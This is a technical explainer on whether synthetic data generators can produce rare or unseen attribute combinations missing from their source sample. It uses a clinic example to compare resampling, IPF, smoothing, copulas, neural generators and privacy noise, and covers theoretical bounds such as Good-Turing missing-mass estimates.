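# Can synthetic data contain rare combinations that its source sample lacks?

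## What it means for a combination to be missing from a sample

Synthetic data is artificial data generated by a model fitted to real records. The statistician Donald Rubin proposed it in 1993 to protect privacy. A statistics office that may not publish its detailed records about individuals can fit a model to them and publish draws from the model instead. People now also use synthetic data to train machine-learning systems, test software, and make up for scarce or expensive real data. The models range from decision trees to deep neural networks.

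A small sample will lack most of the rare cases, which are often the ones a tester wants to see. A model that could supply them would be very useful, provided they could really occur and appeared in roughly the right numbers.

Turner, Stoel and de Wolf (2026), in *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics*, define synthetic data as unit-level data from a statistical model estimated on real microdata, meaning records of individual people, households or firms. They distinguish it from simulated data, which an expert builds from summary statistics and knowledge of the subject. An expert can include a rare case because she knows that it happens, whereas a fitted model has only the real records (the source sample) and any assumptions its designers built into it.

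### Conceivable, real and recorded combinations

A combination, or cell, consists of one value for each attribute under study, such as a woman aged 35 to 44 who works part-time, has a driving licence and lives in a household with two cars. Garrido, Borysov and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis*, sort combinations into three nested sets. The largest, the universal set, contains every combination of the attribute values, the next contains those that exist in the population, and the smallest contains those that appear in the survey. A sampling zero is a combination that exists in the population but is missing from the survey by chance. A structural zero is a combination in the universal set that does not exist in the population, such as the paper's examples of small children with driving licences and unemployed people who travel to work.

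In *Zero Cells*, a set of lecture notes on contingency tables, the statistician Brian Junker (2007) uses probability to distinguish sampling zeros from structural zeros, which he prefers to call "fixed zeros". A sampling zero has a positive probability but no observations so far, so a larger sample would eventually fill it, while a structural zero has a probability of zero.

The two definitions give different results when there are many attributes. Thirty-three yes/no attributes produce more combinations than there are people on Earth, and the Danish travel survey that Garrido and colleagues used has more than 60 variables. Nearly all the possible combinations in a table that large match no existing person. The set definition counts them all as structural zeros, even though people who match them could exist in the future. Garrido and colleagues concede that some "impossible" combinations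 are better described as very unlikely. Junker's definition is safer for rare, high-stakes cases, because the case worth testing may not have happened to anybody yet.

Researchers seldom have a list of impossible combinations, so they treat those absent from a large dataset as impossible. Hu, Akande and Wang (2020), in *Multiple Imputation and Synthetic Data Generation with the R Package NPBayesImputeCat*, begin with cases that nobody would dispute, such as a deceased patient with a pulse. But in their worked example they take the 2016 American Community Survey as the population and derive eight structural zeros from it, including a 17-year-old with a bachelor's degree, even though a few people do graduate at that age.

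*Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes* (Abbasi, Patterson and Farooq, 2026) calls a generated person feasible if the same combination appears at least once in a Montreal travel survey that covers about 4% of the region's people. A generator would therefore be penalized for producing the profile of a real Montrealer if nobody in the survey shared it. "Unattested" is more accurate than "infeasible" for a combination missing from the survey, because it could be impossible or merely unrecorded.

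Junker's category of fixed zeros also includes cells that stay empty because of how people collect the data. When biologists trap animals twice, the cell for "caught neither time" must be empty, even though there may be many such animals in the woods.

### A thousand patients and one empty cell

Suppose that a clinic's source sample looks like this:

| | Condition B | No condition B |
|---|---|---|
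| Takes drug A | 0 | 20 |
| Does not take drug A | 30 | 950 |

No patient in the sample both takes drug A and has condition B. Perhaps doctors never prescribe A to people with B because it would kill them. Or perhaps A and B are unrelated, and the sample was too small to include anyone with both.

The second explanation is easy to check. In the sample, 2% of patients take the drug and 3% have the condition. If the two are independent, 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006 of patients have both, or six in ten thousand. The chance that a sample of 1,000 includes none of them is (1 − 0.0006)^1000, or about 55%. So even if such patients exist at the rate independence predicts, the clinic's cell is more likely than not to be empty.

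If a sample of n patients contains none with the combination, then with 95% confidence the combination's true rate is below roughly 3/n. Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the rate at which a sample of n patients would contain no cases only 5% of the time. The clinic's sample of 1,000 therefore shows only that the joint rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. In a city of a million people, that allows anywhere from zero to about 3,000 such patients. The expected number under independence is 600.

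Even this 0.3% bound means little if the clinic's staff tend not to write B down. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper on the harms of treatments, warns against reading "zero events detected" as proof that a treatment does no harm, and tells reviewers to ask first how thorough the detection was. A zero is much better evidence when the sample includes nearly everyone. *Missing data as data* illustrates this by contrasting a city where 99% of people report no burglaries with one where only 10% have reported at all.

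*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety evidence, points out that the same arithmetic works inside a subgroup. Only 20 patients take drug A, which is too few for the shortcut to be accurate, but solving the equation directly gives a ceiling of about 14% on the rate of condition B among people who take A. The rate among the other 980 patients is about 3%. So the clinic's data cannot rule out that drug A more than quadruples the risk of the condition, even though none of the patients taking it has the condition.

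The example so far has only two attributes and four cells, but each further yes/no attribute doubles the number of cells. Junker's example of a test with ten true/false questions has 2^10 = 1,024 possible answer sheets, which is more than the clinic has patients, and he calls sampling zeros in such problems "virtually unavoidable". With twenty attributes there are 1,048,576 cells, and a thousand patients can fill at most one in a thousand of them. Many of those cells will be impossible, and Garrido and colleagues note that the number of combinations a population contains may grow more slowly than the number of cells if its members are much alike.

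As attributes are added, the number of possible combinations grows faster than anyone can collect records. Each missing combination is rare, but together they can make up a large share of the population. In the survey data of *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* (2025), the combinations that the sample lacked accounted for about 44% of the population's records. Statisticians call that share the missing mass.

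### Pairings, ranges and blank columns

The patient with both A and B is an unseen pairing of values that each appear in the sample, so a generator would have to recombine those values to produce her. Recombining recorded values cannot produce a patient on twice the highest dose of A in the clinic's file. For that, the generator would have to extrapolate, which means continuing a pattern beyond the range of the data. A third patient has a gene variant that makes A toxic, but the clinic has never tested anyone for it. The file has no column for the variant, so a generator fitted to the file cannot output a value for it.

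The three nested sets describe only unseen pairings, because even the universal set is limited to recorded values of chosen attributes. A generator's success at recombining those values is therefore weak evidence that it can extrapolate, and no evidence about unrecorded factors.

Whether a missing combination is a new pairing of values or includes a value out of range depends partly on how the survey designers grouped the answers. In the Montreal survey, the highest category for cars is "3+" and the highest age group is 75 and older. A household with nine cars is therefore within range and falls in the same cell as a household with three. A generator can output that cell even if the model had no information about nine-car households, so coarse categories can hide a real extrapolation problem.

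An unrecorded factor can also make the relationships between recorded columns misleading. If the gene variant is common in one region and rare in another, the link between drug and condition that the model learns from a clinic in one region may be wrong for a clinic in the other, and no one could tell from the file.

### Four questions about a generated record

Suppose someone hopes that a generator fitted to the clinic's file will produce patients with both A and B. There are four questions to ask, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the others.

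1. Can the generator output the combination?
2. Is the combination possible?
3. Is its frequency right?
4. Is the rest of the record right, including any label?

Whether synthetic data can contain the missing combination depends on the method. A program that resamples whole records will never produce it, while one that draws each column separately will produce it in about six records out of ten thousand.

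By the same arithmetic, the column-by-column program would also generate records of toddlers with driving licences, so whether a combination is possible needs a separate check. *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (2025) reports that deep generative models which recover sampling zeros often produce structural zeros too, and that most have no explicit mechanism for distinguishing the two. The sample alone is unlikely to provide one, since both kinds of cell have a count of zero in it. Either someone adds outside knowledge, such as the minimum driving age, or the model relies on a guess about which empty cells resemble the filled ones.

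Estimating frequency is harder still, because any positive number for an empty cell depends on an assumption. Junker gives an example in which 11 animals were trapped both times, 34 only the first time, and 43 only the second. If the two catches are independent, the number never caught is 34 × 43 / 11, or about 133, with a standard error of about 50. The three counts cannot be used to test whether the catches are independent. For the clinic, the same reasoning gives an expected 20 × 30 / 950, or 0.63, patients with both A and B. Unlike the number of animals never caught, the clinic's count was observed to be zero, but a sample of 1,000 is too small to distinguish an expected count of 0.63 from an expected count of zero. If doctors avoid the pairing, 0.63 is too high, and if the drug causes the condition, it is too low. The 0.3% ceiling should not be used as an estimate either. Regulators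 use the rule of three to assign frequencies to side effects that never appeared in trials, and the drug-safety review cautions that this can make some of them look more common than they are.

Even if a generator produces a real combination at the correct frequency, it can get the rest of the record wrong. Suppose the file also notes whether each patient had a serious bleed, and that bleeds are rare in patients on A alone or with B alone but frequent in patients with both. The source sample has no patients with both, so it contains no evidence of the higher risk. A generator that fills in the bleed column from the separate effects of A and B will record most of its patients with both as having had no bleed, and a model trained on those records will dangerously underestimate the risk.

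Using a more flexible model does not guarantee that synthetic data will preserve the relationships in the original data. Turner and colleagues point out that modelling columns independently destroys the correlations between them. They also point out that generative adversarial networks (pairs of neural networks in which one produces records and the other tries to tell them from real ones) do not necessarily preserve the original data's causal structure. In time-series work, this has led to spurious findings and sometimes to reversed effects.

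Researchers have started to use separate measures for some of these questions. Abbasi and colleagues measure novelty, the share of sampling zeros that a generator recovers, separately from feasibility. They add a "count-aware" version of novelty that also checks whether the recovered combinations appear in realistic numbers. Many evaluations report fewer measures, so readers can easily mistake a good score on one for a good score on all of them.

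### The claim that synthetic data cannot contain what its source lacks

Official guidance differs on whether synthetic data can fill gaps in its source. The UK Statistics Authority's *Data Quality and Bias* says that synthetic data "only serves to mimic" the data behind it, so anything the original sample missed will also be missing from the synthetic version. The EU's data-protection supervisor, the EDPS, likewise writes that synthetic data can only mimic real data and may not cover some outliers. By contrast, GovTech Singapore's *Why Use Synthetic Data?* recommends it for "expanding coverage of rare patterns".

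Taken literally, the claim that nothing new can appear is only about what a generator can output. It is true for a factor that nobody recorded. It is also true for unseen pairings if the generator merely copies, like the extreme model described in *What is Synthetic Data?* that returns duplicates of the real records. But the same article says that people normally expect a trained generator to produce examples outside its training data, and even the crude column-by-column program does so.

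The claim is much better supported as a statement about frequency. In *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026) prove that draws from a model built on the sample alone add no Fisher information (a measure of how precisely data can estimate an unknown quantity) about the population beyond what the sample already holds. The clinic could generate a million patients column by column and find about 600 with both A and B. But its evidence about real patients would still be a sample of a thousand in which nobody had both, and the upper limit on the combination's frequency would still be 0.3%.

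## Which methods can fill an empty cell

If the clinic's staff use different methods to generate a million synthetic patients from the same file of 1,000, the number who both take drug A and have condition B ranges from none to about 2,000, depending on how each method treats an empty cell.

### Copying and reweighting real records

Resampling whole records requires no assumptions about patients the clinic has not seen, so it cannot produce any with both A and B. In the survey data used in *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models*, the sample contained 30,820 of the population's 264,005 combinations, so resampling could reproduce at most 11.67% of them.

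Iterative proportional fitting (IPF) adjusts a sample to match known totals, usually from a census. Suppose a health registry shows that 25,000 of the city's million residents take A and 40,000 have B. IPF starts from the clinic's counts and multiplies the counts for people who take A by whatever factor gives the right total. It does the same for people who don't take A, then repeats both steps for B.

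| | Clinic's count | After matching the totals for A | After matching the totals for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 20 | 25,000 | 24,738 |
| B only | 30 | 29,847 | 40,000 |
| Neither | 950 | 945,153 | 935,262 |

The factor for people who take A is 1,250, and 1,250 × 0 is 0. The second step leaves the total for A slightly too low, so the program repeats both steps until all the totals match. The result is 25,000 people with A only, 40,000 with B only and 935,000 with neither. The drug and the condition are both more common in the registry than in the clinic's file, but the empty cell stays at 0 because every step is a multiplication.

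Population modellers call this the zero-cell problem. *Pairing for Generation of Synthetic Populations* (2020) gives the usual workarounds, which are to replace the zero with a very small probability or to merge categories until every cell contains some records. The first may not help, because IPF only produces a count for each cell. To turn the counts into people, the program copies real households from the survey, as *Copula-based transferable models for synthetic population generation* (2023) describes, and an empty cell has no household to copy. *SPEW* (2017), a project that builds synthetic populations for countries around the world, uses a distance measure to choose which records to copy. Its strictest setting allows only exact matches, and a looser one allows near matches, but copying a patient who takes A and does not have B cannot produce a patient who takes A and has B.

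Abbasi and colleagues write that most traditional methods of population synthesis share this limit and can only reproduce combinations already in the sample.

### Adding a fraction of a patient to each cell

A more direct fix is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts, as if the clinic had seen an extra half patient in every cell. The table becomes 0.5, 20.5, 30.5 and 950.5, with a total of 1,002. The share of patients with both A and B is then 0.5/1,002, or about 500 in a million.

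Nothing in the clinic's file supports the choice of 0.5. The function described in *Synthesis of a group of categorical variables from a saturated model*, part of the documentation for the R package synthpop, adds one imaginary patient in total by default. Dividing that patient equally among four cells adds a quarter of a patient to each and produces about 250 synthetic patients with both.

Adding the same amount to every cell fills the empty ones by assuming that all cells are equally likely before anyone looks at the data. An impossible combination, such as a toddler with a driving licence, therefore gets the same addition as a patient with A and B. In a large table, the imaginary patients this adds also outnumber the real ones. With twenty yes/no attributes, adding 0.5 to every cell adds 524,288 imaginary patients to the clinic's 1,000, and more than 99% of the synthetic records would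 come from them.

*Using saturated count models for user-friendly synthesis of categorical data* (Jackson, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of much smaller additions. The model is saturated, meaning that each cell has its own parameter. The program draws each cell's synthetic count from a Poisson distribution whose average is the real count. Without any addition, a cell with a real count of zero always stays at zero and a cell with one real person comes out empty 37% of the time, so the synthetic data has even fewer rare combinations than the original.

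One test used a stand-in for the English School Census with about 8.2 million pupils and 3.5 million cells, 90% of them empty. Adding 0.02 to each empty cell raised the share of cells with exactly one synthetic pupil from 1.8% to 3.6%. About half of these lone pupils therefore had no real counterpart. This helped privacy because an intruder could no longer assume that a lone synthetic pupil matched a real one, but it distorted the statistics. Adding even 0.005 changed the estimates in a model of ethnicity, age and language by an average of −23.5%, compared with −1.7% when nothing was added.

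### Assuming that attributes are unrelated

Drawing each column separately assumes that the condition is just as common among people who take the drug as among everyone else, so it gives about 600 patients with both, as calculated earlier.

IPF gives the same answer if it starts from a table of ones. Matching the clinic's totals for A (20 and 980) turns the four ones into 10, 10, 490 and 490. Matching the totals for B (30 and 970) then turns those into 0.6, 19.4, 29.4 and 950.6. A count of 0.6 patients in a thousand is 600 in a million. So IPF can fill a cell that is empty in the sample only if the starting table doesn't have a zero there.

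Statisticians use IPF this way to fit log-linear models, in which they choose which relationships between attributes to preserve. Jackson and colleagues explain that leaving a relationship out amounts to assuming independence. A common compromise, and the default in synthpop's *Synthesis of a group of categorical variables by iterative proportional fitting*, is to preserve all relationships between pairs. Such a model can normally fill a cell if the three attribute values in it have occurred in pairs but never all together. By itself it cannot fill the clinic's cell, because the table for A and B is one of the pairs it reproduces, including the zero. (The synthpop function also adds one imaginary patient by default, so in practice its output would not be exactly zero.)

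Sequential regression trees may or may not fill an empty cell. The program builds a record one column at a time, starting with a value for drug A. It then uses a decision tree to sort the real patients into groups, and copies the value for B from a random patient in the group that matches the record so far. Because every value comes from a real patient, trees normally produce no new values, but they can produce new pairings when a group contains different kinds of patients.

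If the clinic's tree separates patients who take A from the rest, the group for A contains 20 people, none with B, so no synthetic patient has both. If the tree leaves everyone together, 3% of the group have B and about 600 synthetic patients have both. Tree-building software normally makes a split only if the resulting groups are noticeably more uniform. Separating the 20 patients makes the groups more uniform by well under 1%, so a program that requires a 1% improvement will leave them with the others. This setting, which few users would think about, can therefore determine whether the combination appears. Trees with finer splits also tend to copy their source sample. Manrique-Vallier and Hu, in *Bayesian Non-parametric Generation of Fully Synthetic Multivariate Categorical Data*, found that such trees could largely reproduce a sample of US census data.

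Some sequential programs start from a complete record and revise one column at a time. Manrique-Vallier and Hu point out that these programs can miss possible combinations. Suppose a file has one column for whether a patient is alive and another for whether there is a death certificate. To change a record from "alive, no certificate" to "dead, certificate", the program must change one column first, but either change gives an impossible record, so it can never get from one combination to the other.

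A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows between attributes that depend on each other directly. Each attribute has a table of its probabilities given its parents, which are the attributes that point to it. Attributes with no arrow between them are unrelated once their parents are known. If the clinic's network has an arrow from A to B, B's table gives patients on A a 0/20 chance of having B, so the cell stays empty.

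But suppose the file also records age, and the network has arrows from age to A and from age to B but none between A and B. Say that 200 of the 1,000 patients are over 65, and that they include 16 of the 20 who take A and 24 of the 30 who have B. Among the over-65s, 8% take A and 12% have B, so the network gives an expected 200 × 0.08 × 0.12 = 1.92 patients with both. The 800 younger patients add 0.03. The total is 1.95 in a thousand, or 1,950 in a million, more than three times as many as when every column is independent.

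A latent class mixture works in the same way, except that the program infers the groups from the data. It assumes that each patient belongs to one of K unrecorded classes and that attributes are independent within a class. The probability of a record x is

Pr(x) = Σₖ πₖ × λ₁ₖ(x₁) × λ₂ₖ(x₂) × … × λⱼₖ(xⱼ)

where πₖ is the share of patients in class k, and each λ is the probability of that attribute's value within the class. If the inferred classes happened to match the two age groups, this model would also produce 1,950 patients with both. In the Bayesian version that Manrique-Vallier and Hu use, every value has some probability in every class. No product is ever exactly zero, so the model can output every cell in the table, including the impossible ones.

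### Filling the space between records

SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique) gives a classifier more examples of a rare class. It picks a real record from the class, picks one of its nearest neighbours in the same class, and creates a new record at a random point on the line between them. If two patients had a serious bleed, one aged 60 on 10 mg of a drug and the other aged 70 on 30 mg, a record halfway between them would be a patient aged 65 on 20 mg. The method assumes that whatever lies between two members of a class also belongs to it, which is wrong if, for example, the drug comes only in 10 mg and 30 mg tablets and nobody takes two.

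SMOTE would not give the clinic a patient with both A and B. If the staff ask for more patients with B, SMOTE interpolates between the 30 real ones, who are all off drug A, so the new patients are off it too. Asking for more patients on A fails for the same reason. SMOTE also never generates a dose above the highest one in the file.

A copula separates the distribution of each column from the way the columns vary together. With a Gaussian copula, the program converts each column to scores on a bell curve, measures the correlations between the scores, draws new sets of correlated scores, and converts them back into values. In the clinic's synthetic data, a patient takes A if the first score is in the top 2% and has B if the second is in the top 3%. Unless the correlation is exactly −1, some patients will both take A and have B.

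The program still has to estimate that correlation. If it uses the ordinary correlation between the clinic's two yes/no columns, which is −0.025, about 520 synthetic patients in a million have a yes in both. If it picks the correlation that best reproduces the clinic's table, it gets −1, and no synthetic patients do. Filling the cell assumes that the bell-curve relationship also holds for a combination that no patient in the clinic's data has.

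### Why some neural networks fill gaps and others lose rare groups

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two neural networks. The encoder turns each real record into a small cloud of points on an internal map, and the decoder turns any point on the map into probabilities for the values in each column. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each real record (strictly, an upper bound on it). This penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a VAE that gave almost no probability to the 20 patients on drug A would score very badly. Giving some probability to records missing from the sample carries no comparable penalty.

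Training also pulls the clouds towards the centre of the map, where they overlap. A point between the patients who take A and those who have B may decode into a patient with both. This tendency to cover every real group and some of the gaps between them is called mode covering. It rests on the assumption that points between familiar kinds of patients are plausible patients too. Users can't inspect this assumption as a single number, as they can the 0.5 in the earlier method.

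In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network is trained to produce records that a second network, the detector, mistakes for real ones. The first network gets feedback only on the records it produces. Suppose it never produces anyone who takes A, and that 2% of real patients do. Given an equal mix of real and synthetic records, a perfect detector would be right 51% of the time from this omission alone, against 50% for guessing. Training therefore does little to bring the missing group back, and GANs tend to lose rare groups altogether, a failure called mode dropping. A GAN that has lost everyone on A cannot produce a patient on both A and B, even if every record it produces looks realistic.

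These are only tendencies. Some GANs have training rules designed to prevent mode dropping, and a VAE with a powerful enough decoder may stay close to the real records. Measuring how many missing combinations a network recovers requires a test against a known population. This is also true of diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into records, and language models, which can write records as text.

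### Combinations created by privacy noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect what a program publishes. Programs usually stay within it by adding random noise to the counts. Suppose the clinic adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each cell. The empty cell's count is as likely to become 4 as −4. If the program resets negative counts to zero and keeps the positive ones, the cell contains two patients on average, or about 2,000 in a million.

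The noise put those patients there without any medical assumption, and it can add patients to impossible cells in the same way. McKenna, Mullins and colleagues (2022) warn in *AIM* that noise can create such spurious records, especially when the privacy protection is strong, and that these records may lead analysts to distrust the data.

In a table with a million cells, the noise would outweigh the counts of real patients, so private generators measure many small tables instead. For a dataset with around 100 attributes, *PrivSyn* (2020) uses all the single-attribute tables and about 500 two-attribute tables. AIM first measures the single columns, which gives a model where all columns are independent. It then repeatedly finds a table that the model reproduces badly, measures that table with noise, and refits the model. For the clinic, AIM would start with roughly 600 patients in a million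 having both A and B, and would change that number only if it later measured the two together. An older method that McKenna and colleagues describe starts by treating all cells as equally likely, so before its first measurement, a quarter of the clinic's synthetic patients would have both.

### Forbidding impossible combinations by hand

The simplest way to remove impossible combinations is to delete those records after generating the data. *"Minus-One" Data Prediction Generates Synthetic Census Data with Good Crosstabulation Fidelity* (2024) deletes cases such as married four-year-olds. This removes about 3% of the rows, with almost no change in the paper's measures of accuracy.

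McKenna and colleagues object that deleting records can bias the rest of the data. Suppose 5% of a population are toddlers and 60% of all people have a driving licence. If a generator draws the two columns separately, toddlers with licences will make up 3% of its records. Deleting those records lowers the share of toddlers from 5% to about 2%. To end up with 5% after the deletions, the generator would have to start with 12.5% toddlers.

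Manrique-Vallier and Hu build this correction into the latent class model. The user lists the forbidden combinations, and the fitting program adds about as many imaginary records in those cells as the unrestricted model would produce. It then estimates the classes from the real and imaginary records together. When the generator draws a forbidden record, it discards it and draws again, and the remaining records have the right proportions.

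The list of rules can be short even when the table is huge. The test used 17 attributes from the 2000 US census in California, which gave about 55 billion cells. A list of 73 rules about pairs of attributes marked more than 52 billion of them as impossible. One rule, that nobody who rents a home can also own it free and clear, excluded about 4.6 billion cells. For a sample of 10,000 real people, the program needed around 700,000 imaginary ones.

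The rules also improved the results for possible combinations. Manrique-Vallier and Hu drew 200 samples and checked how often 95% confidence intervals from the synthetic data contained the true population value. With the rules, 91% of the intervals contained it in more than 90% of the samples, nearly the same as for the original data. Without the rules, 85% did. Ready-made software doesn't always support such rules. The version of the R package that Hu and colleagues describe can apply them when it fills in missing answers but not when it generates synthetic data.

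AIM gives each combination a weight on a logarithmic scale, and users exclude forbidden combinations by setting their weights to minus infinity. Fitting adds or subtracts only finite amounts, so those weights stay at minus infinity and the probabilities stay at zero. On an ordinary scale, this is the same as multiplying zero by a finite number, which is why IPF kept the clinic's cell empty. McKenna and colleagues tested this on a dataset of fire incidents with 2,696 forbidden combinations, such as postcodes paired with the wrong city. The error fell in six of nine privacy settings and rose slightly in the other three.

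The modeller has to know whether a blank cell means zero or missing data. *Animarium* (2026), a technical report on synthetic populations built from Italian census tables, describes a model that chooses the most even distribution that fits the published tables. The model should forbid a combination with a published zero and leave a missing one unconstrained, but the two look the same in the downloaded files. If the modeller treats a real zero as missing, the model produces large numbers of widowed teenagers. The census publishes nothing about the education of children under nine, so if the modeller treats missing cells as zeros, every level of education is forbidden for them and the model cannot generate those children properly.

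A wrong rule would be just as damaging for the clinic. If a doctor lists A with B as impossible because the two should never occur together, the generator will never produce a patient with both, even though someone could prescribe A by mistake.

### How much of the answer comes from the data

The methods give different rates of having both A and B for the same clinic, and the data on its 1,000 patients cannot show which rate is correct. The last column of this table shows, for each method, how often a sample of 1,000 would include nobody with both A and B if that method's rate were correct.

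| Method | What puts patients in the cell | Patients with both, per million | Chance that a sample of 1,000 has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling, or IPF from the clinic's counts | Nothing | 0 | 100% |
| One imaginary patient shared among the cells | All cells start out equally likely | 250 | 78% |
| 0.5 added to each cell | The same, with more weight | 500 | 61% |
| Gaussian copula with a correlation of −0.025 | A bell-curve relationship | 520 | 59% |
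| Independent columns, or a tree that does not split on A | A and B are unrelated | 600 | 55% |
| Network with age as the only link | A and B are unrelated within each age group | 1,950 | 14% |

The age network uses the clinic's age column in addition to the data the others use, but its prediction is still compatible with the empty cell.

More data would narrow some of these differences. Suppose the clinic had a million patients in the same proportions and still none with both. Adding 0.5 to each cell would give half a patient in a million. The Bayesian latent class model would also approach the true rate, since, as Manrique-Vallier and Hu note, it gets every cell right given enough data. Drawing the columns independently would still give 600, even though a sample this large would almost certainly include some patients with both if the rate were that high. The tree that requires a 1% improvement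 would also still give 600, because the improvement from splitting on A depends on the proportions of patients and not on their number.

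## What can be proved about generating the unseen

The clinic's file is not enough to determine the rate for a single empty cell, but a simple formula can use the file to estimate the total share of the population that falls in empty cells.

### Estimating how much is missing

The estimate of the missing mass is the number of records whose combination occurs exactly once in the sample, divided by the total number of records. Alan Turing devised it, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

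Suppose ten commuters answer a survey about how they travel and where they work. Four drive to an office, three take the bus to a school, one cycles to a hospital, one drives to a farm and one walks to a shop. Three of the ten have a combination that nobody else in the survey has, so the estimate is that 30% of all commuters have a combination missing from the survey.

This works because each of the ten commuters can be treated as a newcomer to the other nine. Three of them have a combination that none of the others has, so an interviewer who had already met the other nine would have found a new combination 30% of the time. The eleventh commuter should have a new combination about as often.

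Let pₖ be the probability of combination k. A sample of n lacks it with probability (1 − pₖ)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ. The combination appears exactly once with probability n pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this probability over all combinations and dividing by n gives the estimate's expected value, Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹. The two sums differ only in the exponent, and on average the estimate is too high by at most 1/n.

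In any one sample the error can be larger. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, quote a bound from McAllester and Ortiz that holds for every population. With probability at least 1 − γ,

|missing mass − estimate| ≤ 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

At 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), the margin is about 16 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 and 1.6 points for a sample of 100,000. The formula does not include the number of cells, so the margin is the same for a table with four cells as for one with billions. The bound assumes independent draws, which a survey of whole households does not provide.

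The estimate gives only the total probability of all unseen combinations. The missing 30% of commuters could be spread across three common combinations or a million rare ones. Some of these could recombine answers already in the survey, such as cycling and working in an office, while others could involve a ferry, which nobody in the survey mentioned. Impossible combinations add nothing to the missing mass, so a high estimate is no evidence that any particular empty cell is possible.

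A low estimate of the missing mass is also weak evidence. The counts in the clinic's table are 0, 20, 30 and 950. Because none is 1, the estimate is zero, even though 0.06% of the city's residents may both take the drug and have the condition. For a single cell chosen in advance, the rule of three is more useful.

### When the missing share becomes an error rate

Kalai and colleagues use the same count to show when a generator has to make things up. Their example is birthdays, because knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help in guessing a new one. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in a training text concern someone whose birthday appears only once. By the Good–Turing argument, about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the text lacks. A model that matches the source's overall frequencies will also make about 20% of its birthday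 statements about such people. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of those statements will be false.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 99%, the model's error rate is at least

s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ

Here, s is the share of training statements whose subject appears only once, w is the number of wrong answers per question (364 for birthdays), and n is the number of training statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model produces statements it gives a high probability and how often those statements occur in the real source.

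With s at 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million training statements but under 8% for a million. For a thousand statements, the third term alone is greater than 1, so the theorem guarantees no minimum.

The theorem still allows a badly calibrated model to make no errors, for example by only repeating its training statements or always answering "I don't know". Resampling likewise keeps impossible patients out of the clinic's synthetic data, because it only repeats records from the source sample.

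Most tables are less arbitrary than a list of birthdays. For example, age is a good guide to who can hold a driving licence. A generator that has the right pattern can therefore fill many empty cells correctly, but it is hard to know whether the pattern is right.

### Two cities that produce the same file

In one hypothetical city, nobody both takes drug A and has condition B, because the combination is fatal. In another, 0.06% of residents have both, and everyone else is distributed as in the first city. A random sample of 1,000 people from the second city includes no such patient about 55% of the time, and those samples have the same distribution as samples from the first city. Given such a sample, a generator with no other information must treat the two cities alike, so it will be wrong about the first city if it produces the combination and wrong about the second if it doesn't.

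Adding randomness does not solve this. If the program fills an empty cell with probability q, it is wrong about the first city with probability q and about the second with probability 0.55 × (1 − q). The best compromise is a q of about 0.35, which makes the program wrong about each city about 35% of the time.

A sample of 10,000 records from the second city would almost always include a patient with both. But the same problem would then arise for a city where the rate is 0.006%, so collecting more data only moves the problem to rarer combinations.

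Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, prove a version of this argument for the gaps between records. The records are points on a line from 0 to 1, and a program must choose between two generators, one for the lower half of the line and one for the upper half. Every point in one half is valid, while the other half has only scattered valid points, though so many that a sample is unlikely to include the same one twice. Half of the training data comes from each side, and on both sides it looks like evenly spread random points.

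For any rule the program uses, some population will make it pick the wrong half more than a third of the time. When it does, everything it generates is invalid, although the other generator would have made no errors. The same problem arises when SMOTE generates a patient halfway between two real ones.

This theorem covers only programs that must choose from a fixed set of generators. A program that can build its own generator could avoid all invalid output by copying the sample, but Wu and colleagues call that undesirable because such a program does not generalize.

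### What an assumption is worth

Dale and colleagues' proof that synthetic records add no Fisher information belongs to a family of results called data-processing inequalities. If X is the sample, Z is the synthetic data and P is the population, then

I(P; Z) ≤ I(P; X)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds, however many records the generator produces, if the sample is its only connection to the population.

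But the generator often also uses information from outside the sample, such as a registry's totals, the minimum driving age, or a model already trained on other hospitals' records. Synthetic data can then be more informative about the population than the sample is. The inequality still applies, but X now has to include everything that went into the generator.

Even an unsupported assumption can replace a lot of data if it is true. If drug A and condition B are unrelated, the clinic can estimate the joint rate by multiplying 2% by 3%, with a standard error of about 29% of the result. To match that precision by counting patients who have both, it would need about 20,500 records, about 19,500 more than it has. In the city where the pairing is fatal, the same calculation gives a rate of 0.06% with the same apparent precision, but the true rate is zero.

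Wu and colleagues also show that a program free to build its own generator can produce output that is as varied as the real source and rarely invalid, if the user knows in advance that the set of valid records belongs to a family with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible the family is, as the largest number of cases that its rules can divide into "valid" and "invalid" in every possible way. In the worst case, the number of records the program needs grows with the VC dimension.

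One example is a rule that drivers must have reached a minimum age, which the generator doesn't know. The set of possible rules, one for each minimum age, has a VC dimension of 1, because no minimum age allows a younger person to drive and forbids an older one. If the youngest licence holder in the sample is 18, the generator can safely produce one aged 83, even if the sample has none. It misses only licence holders younger than 18. If the sample has 99 licence holders, on average about 1% of all licence holders are younger than the youngest in the sample.

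If any set of ages might be legal, the VC dimension equals the number of ages, and seeing licence holders aged 82 and 84 does not prove that an 83-year-old may drive. Assuming that the law sets just a minimum age gives a better result only because it rules out most of these sets in advance. If the country also withdraws licences at 90, a generator built on this assumption will produce illegal drivers aged 95.

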